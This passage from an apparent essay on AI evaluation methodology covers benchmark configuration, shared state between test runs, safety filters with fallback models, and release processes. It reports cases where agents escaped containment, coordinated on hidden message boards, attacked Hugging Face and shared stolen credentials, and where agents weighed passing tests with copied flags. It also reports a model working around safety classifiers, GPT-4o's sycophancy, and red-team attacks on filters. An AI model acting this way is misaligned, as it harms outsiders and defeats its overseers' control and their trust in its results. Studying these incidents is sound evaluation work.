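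None of the three changes affected Anthropic's API. A laboratory testing Opus 4.6 through the API in early April would have been right about the model but learned nothing about the decline that Claude Code's users were reporting. People who think of serving and product settings as noise can fairly say that this laboratory did its job, provided its report was about the model. A company choosing a coding assistant would have needed a test of Claude Code itself, in the version it was about to install.

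Both accounts come from the company whose product failed, and outsiders can't verify most of the figures. Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality to cope with demand rests on its word alone. The admissions are easier to believe because they reflect badly on the company.

### Limits on memory and length

Agent benchmarks add another set of machines, the ones the agent works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how much their size affects scores. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent carries out through a command line, under six resource settings. The strictest gave each task exactly the memory and processing power that the benchmark recommends, and killed any task that went over. The loosest had no limit. With the same Claude model, harness and tasks, the score rose by 6 points from the strictest setting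 to the loosest.

When resources were raised from the recommended amount to three times that amount, the share of tasks that crashed for infrastructure reasons fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely moved because most of the runs that no longer crashed failed anyway. Above three times, crashes fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4 points, because the agent could now succeed with methods that had been impossible before. On one statistical task, for example, some models begin by installing a large collection of data-science software, which under a tight limit exhausts the memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory.

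A tight limit therefore favors agents that use few resources, while a generous one favors those that make good use of resource-heavy tools. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction across its own models but varied in size, so the choice of limit, like the choice of harness, can change the gap between two models. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, five times the baseline memory added only 1.54 points.

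Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of computing resources and a higher ceiling, close enough together that scores at the two differ by no more than chance would explain. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until testers have documented and matched the set-up. Terminal-Bench used this method to calibrate time, processing power and memory for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Terminal-Bench also repaired some tasks and dropped others for the new version, so better calibration may not explain the whole improvement.

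Verma's book reports the most extreme effect of a limit, in this case on answer length. He gave an open model, Qwen3-8B, 1,319 school mathematics problems and varied only the maximum number of tokens it could produce. With a maximum of 8 tokens it scored 0.08%, because the software cut off every answer. It scored 51.55% with 256 tokens, 92.04% with 512 and 93.18% with 1,024. The 8-token score is obviously not a measure of ability, but the 256-token score looks plausible for a mediocre model. The share of answers that the software cut off, 59.2% at 256 tokens, reveals the problem and is easy to report.

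### Stating whether the cache is on

Benchmarks of computing speed have had to be more explicit about cache settings, because a cache can make a slow machine look fast. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, runs InferenceX, a benchmark of how quickly different chips and software serve models. For tests with random prompts of fixed length, it switches prefix caching off unless a test's published set-up enables it. This prevents unrelated requests from artificially speeding one another up, so the result reflects the work of processing a whole prompt.

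InferenceX also has a scenario called AgentX, which replays long agent sessions. It keeps caching on because real agents resend almost the same text at every step. As SemiAnalysis explains, the size of the cache and the rule for emptying it are part of what AgentX measures, and the benchmark reports the cache hit rate beside each result. Readers can therefore tell that the cache is inside the system boundary in AgentX, although it is outside the boundary in the other test.

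A stated boundary also needs enforcement. MLPerf (2019), a suite of speed benchmarks, describes its subject as the performance of a machine-learning system. People may call a figure an MLPerf result only if they followed the letter and spirit of the benchmark's rules, and the organisation decides whether they have used the name properly. The maintainers of an agent leaderboard could similarly list only scores reported with their resource limits, access route, dates and cache settings.

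## Tool and environment state in the cyber tests of July 2026

An agent can change files on its test machine and anything else its tools can reach, and some of these changes can outlast the run. In July 2026, agents in cyber evaluations at two organisations used material that other agents had left for them. Both organisations had isolated the agents' machines, but the shared material was stored elsewhere.

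### Public messages from a UK test run

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted challenges on two cyber ranges, one established and one new. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. The agents could use the open internet, and the developers' filters against cyber misuse were off.

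In 10 of the runs, agents did things outside the scope of the test, some of them aimed at real people. One of these actions also led to carryover. An agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and giving instructions for reusing the accounts and other artefacts it had left behind. Later agents found and used these.

UK AISI put the agents in virtual machines "to isolate the agents from other AISI infrastructure". This seems to have worked, since the institute reports that no agent tried to break out or attack its systems. But the virtual machines did not isolate the agents from each other. Even using a new virtual machine for every run and wiping it at the end would have left the messages in place, because they were on GitHub's servers.

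The later runs therefore didn't all start from the same state, whether or not the inherited accounts helped solve the challenge. As in the invented example of the hundred runs, the usual error bar could be misleading. UK AISI also wanted to compare the two ranges, and contact between agents on one of them could be mistaken for a difference in difficulty.

The runs also differed in configuration. In some, a mistake in the task prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. An evaluator can find such a mistake by comparing the prompts. To find out what each agent inherited from GitHub, the evaluator has to read through the runs and see which pages and accounts the agent used, and when.

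### One package repository behind many sandboxes

A much larger case began on 8 July, when OpenAI started experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. METR investigated because about 700 of these agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face, but the runs were no longer independent well before the attack because of the message board.

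According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container, a closed-off software environment with its own files and processes. But many tasks require an agent to install software. OpenAI didn't want every container to contact public sites for this, so it gave many agents the same internal package repository, Artifactory, which fetches software packages and keeps copies.

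The messages were stored in a cache of that repository. METR understands that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. Agents could see what others were installing even before anyone wrote a message, and they could write messages with only the permissions needed to install packages. The containers separated the agents' files and processes, but every container could access the same repository.

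A simple condition covers both incidents. Let W(A) be the set of places where run A can write, and R(B) the set of places that run B can read. A can pass something directly to B only if these sets overlap:

W(A) ∩ R(B) ≠ ∅

Running A and B on separate machines means they no longer share local disks, but they can still share a package cache or a public website. A can affect B this way only if it writes before B finishes. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents were on the board at the same time, so even a perfect reset before each run would not have isolated them, because another agent could have written to the cache a minute later.

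Some of OpenAI's containers reset during the experiments. METR explains that a reset would return the agent's memory to an earlier point and erase recent activity from its transcript, but leave its messages on the board. A reset can therefore erase evidence of carryover while the carryover persists. METR thinks resets partly explain why most of the transcripts it studied are missing a small amount of activity.

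The agents passed a lot on to each other. About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and received a dossier of the founder's research so far. The newcomer then began assigning work to others. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had received assignments that traced back to this agent. Other agents with identical tasks formed teams.

The board also held a general method for producing flags, the strings of data that agents submit as proof of success. Many agents thought the scorer would check how they obtained a flag and reject one that came from the board. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting a flag from the board.

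Contact between agents was also uneven across tasks and settings. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to take part. Comparing low and high reasoning effort in these runs would therefore partly mean comparing agents that had little contact with others to agents that had a lot.

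METR has stronger evidence for the board's existence and location than for the details of what agents did there. The message count comes from a copy of the cache, but METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to do most of the reading. METR warns that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about.

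### A message board that came back

OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another notes on an earlier board in the package repository since May. After the repository failed in early July, OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and put a rebuilt version into service on 6 July. The cyber evaluations resumed the next day, and on 8 July the agents had a new board that used a different function of the repository.

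Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while an earlier board was in use. Some of that training rewarded agents for using improvised channels, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea more obvious to them later. If so, the earlier runs had changed the model's weights (θ in the notation of the first section) as well as s, so rebuilding the repository could clear the old messages but not undo what the model had learned.

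The habit may not be the whole explanation. The rebuilt repository still served many agents at once, and some tasks were still impossible. METR found that it was usually agents with impossible tasks that looked for a way to cheat through the repository and came across other agents. A model without that training might have found the same opportunity. Putting a differently trained model in the same environment could test this, but a direct comparison would also need the research model, which OpenAI has since deactivated and closed to its researchers.

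### A refund made too early

Carryover through tools can also happen without a cyberattack or thousands of agents. Mishra and Mishra (2026) came across it in *When Does Memory Help?* while testing whether agents use facts from earlier sessions. Their agents handle customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, using tools that read and change a database. The sessions, called episodes, come in series of four to six about the same customers or projects.

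In one episode, for example, a customer and the agent agree on the amount of a partial refund, and the customer tells the agent not to issue it yet. In a later episode, called the probe, the agent is asked for the refund but isn't told the amount again. A program then checks whether the database contains the right refund. Before the tests, an automated check confirms that the amount appears in neither the probe's inputs nor the initial database, so the agent has to remember it.

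In early trials, some agents issued the refund immediately. The correct refund was therefore already in the database when the probe began, and the program recorded a success even if the agent had remembered nothing. The automated check couldn't prevent this because it ran on the database before any agent had changed it.

Mishra and Mishra solved the problem by scoring changes. Let g(w) be 1 if the database w meets the goal and 0 if it does not. A test that looks only at the end state gives a score of g(w_end). Their version is equivalent to

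score = g(w_end) × (1 − g(w_start)).

The agent gets credit only if the goal was unmet at the start of the episode and met at the end. If an earlier episode has already produced the refund, g(w_start) is 1, and the score is 0 whatever the agent does. In the pilot study's 9,940 episodes, 22 probes began with the goal already met, and all 22 counted as failures.

That is only about one probe in 200, by our estimate, but a few inherited successes could still have distorted individual results. The published scores move in steps of 0.05, which suggests about 20 probes behind each one, so a single false success would raise a score by 0.05. The agents without memory scored zero on the probes in all nine combinations of subject and difficulty. These zeros are the best evidence that the facts could reach an agent only through memory, and an inherited refund could have raised one of them above zero.

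Counting the 22 probes as failures is cautious but not entirely fair, because an agent scores zero even when it correctly declines to repeat a refund it sees in the database. Reporting these cases separately would avoid this. Restoring the database before each probe would create a new problem, because the agent's memory might include a refund that is missing from the database.

Scoring by change also misses carryover that makes the goal easier to reach but doesn't already meet it. If an earlier agent leaves a half-finished program, the next one can complete it and get full credit. Likewise, an OpenAI agent that submitted a flag from the message board would have turned a failure into a success within its own run. To detect this help, an evaluator has to examine what the agent read as well as what it changed.

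### Where tools can leave state

The table lists the main places where an agent's tools can leave something a later run can use. Several are outside the machine that an evaluator would normally wipe.

| Place | Example | Who can restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Git history from previous trials in Anthropic's internal tests | The evaluator |
| Databases and caches | The early refund; the messages in OpenAI's package repository | The evaluator, or whoever runs the shared service |
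| Background processes | Programs that reported to OpenAI's message board after an agent had finished | The evaluator, by stopping everything the agent started |
| Credentials | Passwords and keys that OpenAI's agents shared | Whoever issued them |
| External accounts | GitHub accounts reused in UK AISI's runs | The company that hosts the account |
| Public pages | Messages to other agents on GitHub | The host, unless someone has copied the page |

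A password keeps working after the file containing it is deleted, so an agent that has already read it, or finds another copy, can use it until the issuer cancels it. OpenAI reports that one agent posted 14 working credentials for other people's Hugging Face accounts on the board, where agents in later evaluations could find them. OpenAI could delete the post, but it needed Hugging Face's help to cancel the credentials.

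Cleaning up accounts and public pages also depends on outsiders. UK AISI worked with GitHub to remove the artefacts and notify the users the agents had contacted. OpenAI's agents used someone's account at another company as storage from 9 to 13 July, so wiping OpenAI's own repository would not have removed everything they had saved.

An evaluator also has to find these places. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that passed through the package repository. METR searched the transcripts and found that agents also exchanged files through outside services. A list of such places made before a test is therefore only a starting point, especially when the agents are good at finding unintended uses for software.

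### Tool descriptions as configuration

Tools add configuration to a test as well as state. Before a model can use a tool, the harness has to put the tool's name, description and request format in the prompt. This text could affect the agent's answers even if the agent never uses the tool.

In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026), agents that could save facts for later sessions stored a rule they had found in a document. Leong argues that the memory tool's description primed them to save organisational rules and compliance requirements. With a different description, agents with the same weights might have stored less.

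The record should therefore contain the full text of every tool description, including those of tools the agent didn't use, and not just a note that the agent had "memory and email". If an outside company supplies a tool, the evaluator should save a copy of the description, because the company can reword it without changing the tool's name.

### Open internet access and the revised policy

Internet access is also a configuration choice, and it determines how much state an agent can leave where the evaluator can't reach it. UK AISI allowed it because a capable human attacker would have it, so a test without it could underestimate what a model can do, as a weak harness can. The agents also needed it to download tools for the task.

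Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* (2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, calling the experiment "good science and reasonable practice". He added that monitoring designed for the test should have been running from the start. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that the institute had used no network sandboxing. He did not find the outcome surprising, given that the safety filters were also off.

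Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objected in Scientific American to treating the July incidents as the same failure. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, whereas UK AISI allowed internet access on purpose. That difference is important for security but matters less for carryover, because in both cases one run could write somewhere that another could read.

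UK AISI accepts part of the criticism. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. It will now build fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges, as it already does in its other evaluations. Staff will have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It is also adding monitoring that can block actions during a run and checks to confirm that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

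These changes are mainly meant to protect outsiders, but they could also make the runs more independent. If agents could download tools but not post messages or open accounts, they would have far fewer ways to leave something for one another. Such a rule might still fall short, because agents at OpenAI turned a package repository meant for downloading software into a message board. A download service would need to hide each run's activity from the others, for example by giving every run its own copy.

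OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that its high-risk agents can reach. These agents may use only cached internet access, and only when a task requires it. This should reduce the risk to outsiders, but it keeps runs independent only if one agent cannot leave anything in the cache that another can read.

Stricter controls also make a test less realistic, because real attackers open accounts and post messages. One compromise would be to build imitation websites inside the range, with a separate copy for each run, so that any account or message an agent created would disappear when the run ended. The imitations would have to be convincing, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently. The agents in the July runs used real websites, but UK AISI has not yet established how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario.

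## Safety controls on one model sold as Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

UK AISI ran its July tests with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off, so ordinary customers could not use the systems it tested. Anthropic offers the same model with two different sets of filters. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with filters that block high-risk work in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. It also released Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but lacks some of those filters, to a small number of vetted partners. On 1 September it did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

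In the notation of the first section, the Fable and Mythos models in each pair have the same θ but different safety controls in c. The difference between their scores should therefore show the effect of the controls, but it is hard to interpret because the two names don't always stand for the same controls and a different model may answer a request that the filters have flagged.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June releases of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos describes a two-stage cyber filter. A probe screens all traffic using the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs) and sends anything suspicious to a classifier, which is a separate language model. The outputs of the probe and the classifier together determine whether the filter blocks the conversation. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training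 on its answers, and work on frontier AI development.

The response to a flag depends on how the user reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which is called fallback, and the user sees a notice. A developer using the API gets a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted in to fallback. An evaluator who kept the API's default settings could therefore record a refusal where someone using the app would get an answer.

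### What each name covered

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September pair identifies the version that produced each result, but readers still have to check what that version's name referred to in the test.

| Test | What Anthropic or its testers ran | What the result is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological red-teaming, June | An earlier "helpful-only" version, without the safeguards that make the model refuse | What the model could contribute if nothing made it refuse |
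| Cyber capability, June and September | Mythos with safeguards off | What a vetted cyber customer, or someone who got past the filters, could do |
| Attacks on the filters, June and September | Fable, or Opus 4.8 with similar filters | How hard the filters are to defeat |
| Harmful requests, September | The shared model without production filters, with and without a system prompt | The model's own tendency to refuse, and the effect of the prompt |
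| Behavioural audit with safeguards, September | Fable 5.1 with all filters and fallback; Mythos 5.1 with all but the cyber filters and no fallback | How the complete systems behave in simulated conversations |

Mythos 5.1 thus had no safeguards in the cyber tests but had most of them in this audit. In the harmful-request tests, the model ran without the production filters under either name. Where Anthropic distinguishes the names in those tests, "Fable" means the model with the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, and "Mythos" means the model without a system prompt.

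The prompt alone raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmless response from 94.67% to 99.53%. It also raised wrongful refusals of benign requests from 0% to 0.34%. Fable's classifiers were off, so the 99.53% is not evidence that they work.

Fable 5's score on the same kind of test also changed after its release, rising on claude.ai from 98.51% in June to 99.54% in September, while the API score was 96.94% both times. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of the evaluation, but those would more likely have changed both scores. A change to the website's system prompt or filters seems a better explanation.

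The helpful-only version differs even more from the product because it has different weights. Anthropic used it because the released model's refusals could hide its knowledge of weapons. Anthropic did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the final Mythos 5, but expects their risk-relevant abilities to be broadly similar.

### Tests with the controls off and on

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model could do for someone who wanted to misuse it. The result helps the developer decide which controls the model needs, so the test has to run with the controls off. Otherwise a good filter would make a dangerous model look harmless, and the developer might conclude that the filter was unnecessary. In the terms of OpenAI's playbook, this is a test of strong elicitation.

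In one of Anthropic's cyber tests, a model must turn known crashes in Firefox into working exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Mythos 5.1 later reached 98.0%. Anthropic publishes no Fable scores for its cyber capability tests. It concludes that Fable performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on them, because they consistently trigger the classifiers and Opus 4.8 takes over.

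That conclusion is reasonable, but a published score for the combined system would be better evidence. On ExploitBench, which measures progress in exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. If Opus 4.8 took over after the flag, it would continue a conversation in which the stronger model had already done some of the work. Running whole attempts with Fable 5 until the flag and Opus 4.8 afterwards would show whether this affects the score.

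A deployment-safety test keeps the controls on because it measures what a member of the public can get from the product. The tasks have to be easy enough for the model that its failures aren't mistaken for the effect of strong filters. For its own attacks on Fable 5, Anthropic therefore chose cyber tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 could usually complete. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of them, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 under its default safeguards.

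For the June release, UK AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5, which completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also tested Fable 5's final filters, and its testers got answers to single harmful questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they sometimes got several steps of a longer malicious task but could not reliably get a complete one. The results were interim, and UK AISI warned against treating the time taken as a measure of the filters' relative strength.

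A simple calculation shows why an evaluator needs both results. Suppose the filters miss a share f of attempts, the unfiltered model succeeds at a rate m, and the fallback model succeeds at a rate b. The success rate through the public product is then

f × m + (1 − f) × b.

With the Firefox figures for m and b and an invented f of 5%, that gives 0.05 × 88.4 + 0.95 × 8.8, or about 12.8%. This assumes that Opus 4.8 starts afresh and that its own filters don't intervene. Testing Mythos measures m but not f. Attacking Fable helps to estimate f, but if every attack fails, the testers learn nothing about m, so they don't know how much damage to expect if someone later gets past the safety controls.

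TNW reported in September that a pre-release GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs when UK AISI tested it with its cyber classifiers off. The same caution applies to this result because the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

### What "with fallback" means in a score

Fallback also affects ordinary benchmarks, because the filters sometimes flag harmless work. Anthropic did not treat these cases the same way throughout its September results.

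| Benchmark | What happened when Fable 5.1's safeguards intervened |
|---|---|
| OfficeQA (questions about financial documents) and Legal Agent Benchmark | Opus 4.8 took over after cyber flags, Opus 5 after biology flags |
| Toolathlon (office and data tasks with many tools) | Opus 4.8 took over in 11 of 324 trials; 4 more trials ended and counted as failures |
| ProgramBench with several agents (rebuilding programs) | Opus 5 completed the affected turns |
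| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a desktop computer) | The task scored zero |

A score "with fallback" therefore measures a combination of models, while a score that counts interventions as zero includes only the tasks one model solves without its filters intervening. Suppose the filters flag 10% of tasks, Fable solves 80% of the rest, and the fallback model solves 60% of the flagged ones. The score is 72 + 6 = 78% with fallback and 72% if interventions count as zero. If Fable would also have solved 80% of the flagged tasks, its score with no filters would be 80%.

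This can matter in a close comparison, such as the one on Toolathlon. Fable 5.1 scored 77.8%, or 252 successes in 324 trials, and Opus 5 scored 80.6%, but Anthropic ran Opus 5 with the classifiers off. The safeguards intervened in 15 of Fable's trials, of which 11 involved fallback and 4 ended early. Without the safeguards, Fable's score could have been anywhere from 74.4%, if the model had failed all 15, to 82.4%, if it had succeeded in all of them. So we can't tell from the published figures which model is better at these tasks, even before allowing for chance.

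On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, the handling of safety interventions seems to differ between the two versions of Fable. According to Anthropic's note on interventions, Fable 5 scores zero on the affected tasks, while an Opus model completes them for Fable 5.1. Some of the rise from 17.05% to 31.4% may therefore come from this change rather than the new model.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows the most direct comparison, because Anthropic tested both September versions in the same harness at the same reasoning effort. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The gap is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, and it likely arose because the filters intervened on some tasks. The gap also affects comparisons with other models. Opus 5 scored 52.3%, which is 8.6 points below Mythos 5.1 but only 3.5 below Fable 5.1.

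The score with fallback is more useful to customers who want to know how well Fable will work for them, provided they use the same fallback. People comparing models need the score without controls. Both groups would benefit from knowing the share of runs in which the filters intervened. For multi-agent ProgramBench, Anthropic reports that the fallback model completed at least one turn in 72% of runs but less than 1% of all turns. Anthropic sensibly advises readers to use those scores only to compare ways of organising the agents.

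### Controls that keep state

A filter that judges every message separately treats the fiftieth test like the first. Other controls keep a record of earlier requests:

- An account flag marks a customer whose earlier requests looked dangerous, and can lead to stricter treatment.
- A rate limit counts requests over an hour or a day and rejects those above a maximum.
- A session monitor reads the conversation so far, so that a harmless-looking message can trigger it because of what came before.
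- A routing rule can keep a conversation on another model after a flag.

Fable's cyber filter behaves like a session monitor. 10a Labs, an outside tester, found that its classifiers detected a broader pattern once enough pieces of a task had appeared together. The average of 27 turns before a flag on ExploitBench is consistent with this finding. A test that stopped after ten turns might have missed many of the flags and made the filter look weaker than it is.

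Routing complicates the notation, which treated the weights as fixed during a run. With fallback, the state determines which weights answer:

y ~ P(y | x; θ(s), c, s)

Here θ(s) is Fable's weights until a turn is flagged and the fallback model's weights afterwards. How long the switch lasts also matters, and it seems to differ between evaluations. The fallback model handled few turns in ProgramBench, which suggests that Fable usually resumed after a flagged turn. In the behavioural audit, Anthropic describes the conversation as continuing with the fallback model.

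Account-level controls can affect tests even when each test starts a new conversation. Anthropic gives some verified customers different safeguards, so two accounts can reach different systems through the same interface. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers must allow 30 days of data retention to use Fable. Retention lets a provider review earlier sessions, but this isn't evidence that Fable's answers depend on them.

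A hypothetical provider has two rules. After its filter flags ten of an account's requests in a day, it sends all of that account's requests to a weaker model. After an account makes 40 requests in an hour, it returns an error. An evaluator sends 50 harmful prompts within an hour, each in a new conversation, and the filter flags two in every five.

The tenth flag comes at about prompt 25. Until then the evaluator is testing the normal system, which gives a harmful answer 12% of the time. Prompts 26 to 40 go to the weaker model, which does so 4% of the time. The last ten get only an error message, which the grading program records as safe. The expected number of harmful answers is

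25 × 0.12 + 15 × 0.04 + 10 × 0 = 3.6,

and the evaluator reports a rate of 7.2%. Someone sending a first request would face a rate of 12%. The fiftieth prompt did not reach a model at all.

The order of the prompts would also affect the results by topic. If the biology prompts came last, the system would look safest on biology. Shuffling the prompts would spread the error across topics without removing it. Clearing the conversation wouldn't remove it either, because the provider keeps the counts on its own servers.

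To test a claim about first requests, the provider could reset the account's counts before every prompt, and the evaluator should report errors separately from refusals. But those resets would leave out protection that a persistent attacker meets in practice, so the evaluator should also test whole sequences of prompts without resetting the counts, and report when the account's treatment changed. For large exercises such as Anthropic's public bug bounty, which had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, readers need to know whether participants faced the same account limits as ordinary customers.

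### Who could remove the controls

People who worry about catastrophic misuse can object that all of this is secondary, and that a cautious evaluator should look only at the bare model because filters fail, companies change their rules and thieves steal weights. Anthropic's own assessment is good support for this objection. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state attacker that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

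Which system to test depends on the access a person has. An ordinary customer can't switch off Fable's filters and has to defeat them, so the system to test includes the filters and the fallback model. A vetted customer legitimately gets some of the filters lifted, so the system to test is Mythos with its remaining controls. Someone who stole the weights could remove every external control and perhaps train away the refusals too, so the helpful-only version may be the best guide to that risk. If a developer publishes its weights, anybody can do the same, which makes the case for testing the bare model much stronger.

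The model may also be able to get around a control. During internal use, Anthropic found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. These and a few related cases made up less than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. If an agent can affect a control with its tools, the control needs testing with that agent, because a test against human attackers could miss such failures.

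Evaluating only the bare model would also miss harm that the controls cause. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, but a different model answers for Fable after a classifier raises a flag. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic reasoned that Fable's alignment would be similar to that of Mythos because they share an underlying model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, similarly describes Fable as the same model with classifiers added, which leaves out the replacement model. In the September audit, fallback made several behaviour scores slightly worse because some conversations continued with a less aligned model. Anthropic adds that the replacement is also less capable of giving dangerous help, so the worse scores don't necessarily mean greater danger. False alarms also block legitimate work. Fable 5.1 blocks fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable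 5 did, but still more than Opus 5.

An advantage of results for the bare model is that they remain relevant for as long as the weights are in use, while a result with controls on can become outdated whenever the developer changes a filter. Fable 5.1, for example, allows searches for vulnerabilities in source code, and Anthropic plans to give verified cybersecurity customers access to Mythos 5.1.

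Anthropic changed Fable 5's controls on frontier AI development within two days of the model's launch. According to the original description, quoted in a comment in the Hacker News thread *System Card*, the controls limited the model's effectiveness and would "not be visible to the user". By 11 June, Anthropic had replaced them with fallback to an Opus model. Someone who tested Fable 5 on such work on 10 June could have mistaken the effect of a hidden control for a lack of ability.

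## Release processes and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Anthropic replaced Fable 5's hidden controls without changing the product's name. Developers make decisions like this as part of a release process, the steps for building a new version, testing it, delivering it to users and sometimes withdrawing it. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the weights behind the name GPT-4o, then the system prompt, then the weights again, within about five days.

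### What OpenAI changed

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update made it sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May.

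OpenAI updates ChatGPT's models by training them further. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest case, the total score of an answer a is a weighted sum:

R(a) = w₁R₁(a) + w₂R₂(a) + …

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

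In an invented example, an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal and 2 points lower on user ratings. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 respectively, the honest answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If they change to 0.6 and 0.4, it trails by 0.2, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

The two accounts differ a little on the cause. The first attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second describes several candidate improvements, including ones for user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but they may have caused the problem in combination. But OpenAI also evaluated the combined model before launch, so testing the parts separately can't be the whole explanation.

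### What the tests showed before launch

The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test sets. None of the evaluations used to approve a release tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and usage patterns. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably do well in a test that counts them, so the result was weak evidence that the new training signal had done no harm.

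The expert testers came closest to noticing the problem. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these vague concerns against good metrics, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

User memory may have made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI had seen this happen in some cases, but had no evidence that it happened broadly. A test with an empty memory would miss those cases, for the reasons given in the section on long-term memory.

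### Six stages under one name

| Time in April 2025 | What a ChatGPT user got as "GPT-4o" |
|---|---|
| Before the 24th | The earlier version |
| 24th to 25th | Either version, as the rollout proceeded |
| 25th to late on the 27th | The updated version |
| Late on the 27th to the 28th | The updated version with a revised system prompt |
| 28th to about the 29th | Either version, as the rollback proceeded |
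| Afterwards | An earlier version again |

OpenAI changed the system prompt first because it could do so quickly. The full rollback took about 24 hours, since moving all the traffic at once might have caused new faults. OpenAI had not proactively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. An outside tester who compared GPT-4o on 23 and 26 April would have had little reason to suspect the weights had changed.

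A rollback restores θ and c but does not by itself restore s. Neither account mentions users' conversations with the sycophantic version, or any memories that ChatGPT saved from them.

### The rule that selects a version

In the notation of the first section, the release process selects θ and c. That selection can be written as

(θ, c) = G(n, u, t),

where n is the name someone requests, u is the user or account, and t is the time. During a staged rollout, a developer gives a new version to some users before others, so two people can request the same name at the same moment and get different systems. An A/B test does this on purpose. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it again did so in phases, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*.

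Repeating a test from one account does not reveal such differences if the account stays in the same group. Someone who wants to know how ChatGPT behaves across its users therefore needs to test from several accounts over time, or get the developer's records of who received what.

People who compare models have good reason to leave the release process out of the result. They can request a fixed version, record its name and date, and ignore later changes to the product. Their result remains true of that version and becomes misleading only when somebody uses it to describe the product's current version. Safety claims about a product usually use results this way, so for those claims the release process should count as part of the system.

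### When a result expires

An alias is a name that a developer can point at a new version of a model. OpenAI's alias chat-latest follows the model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, it got a new version on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, 43 to 62 days apart. OpenAI also changed the alias's definition, from the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT in June to the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers in August.

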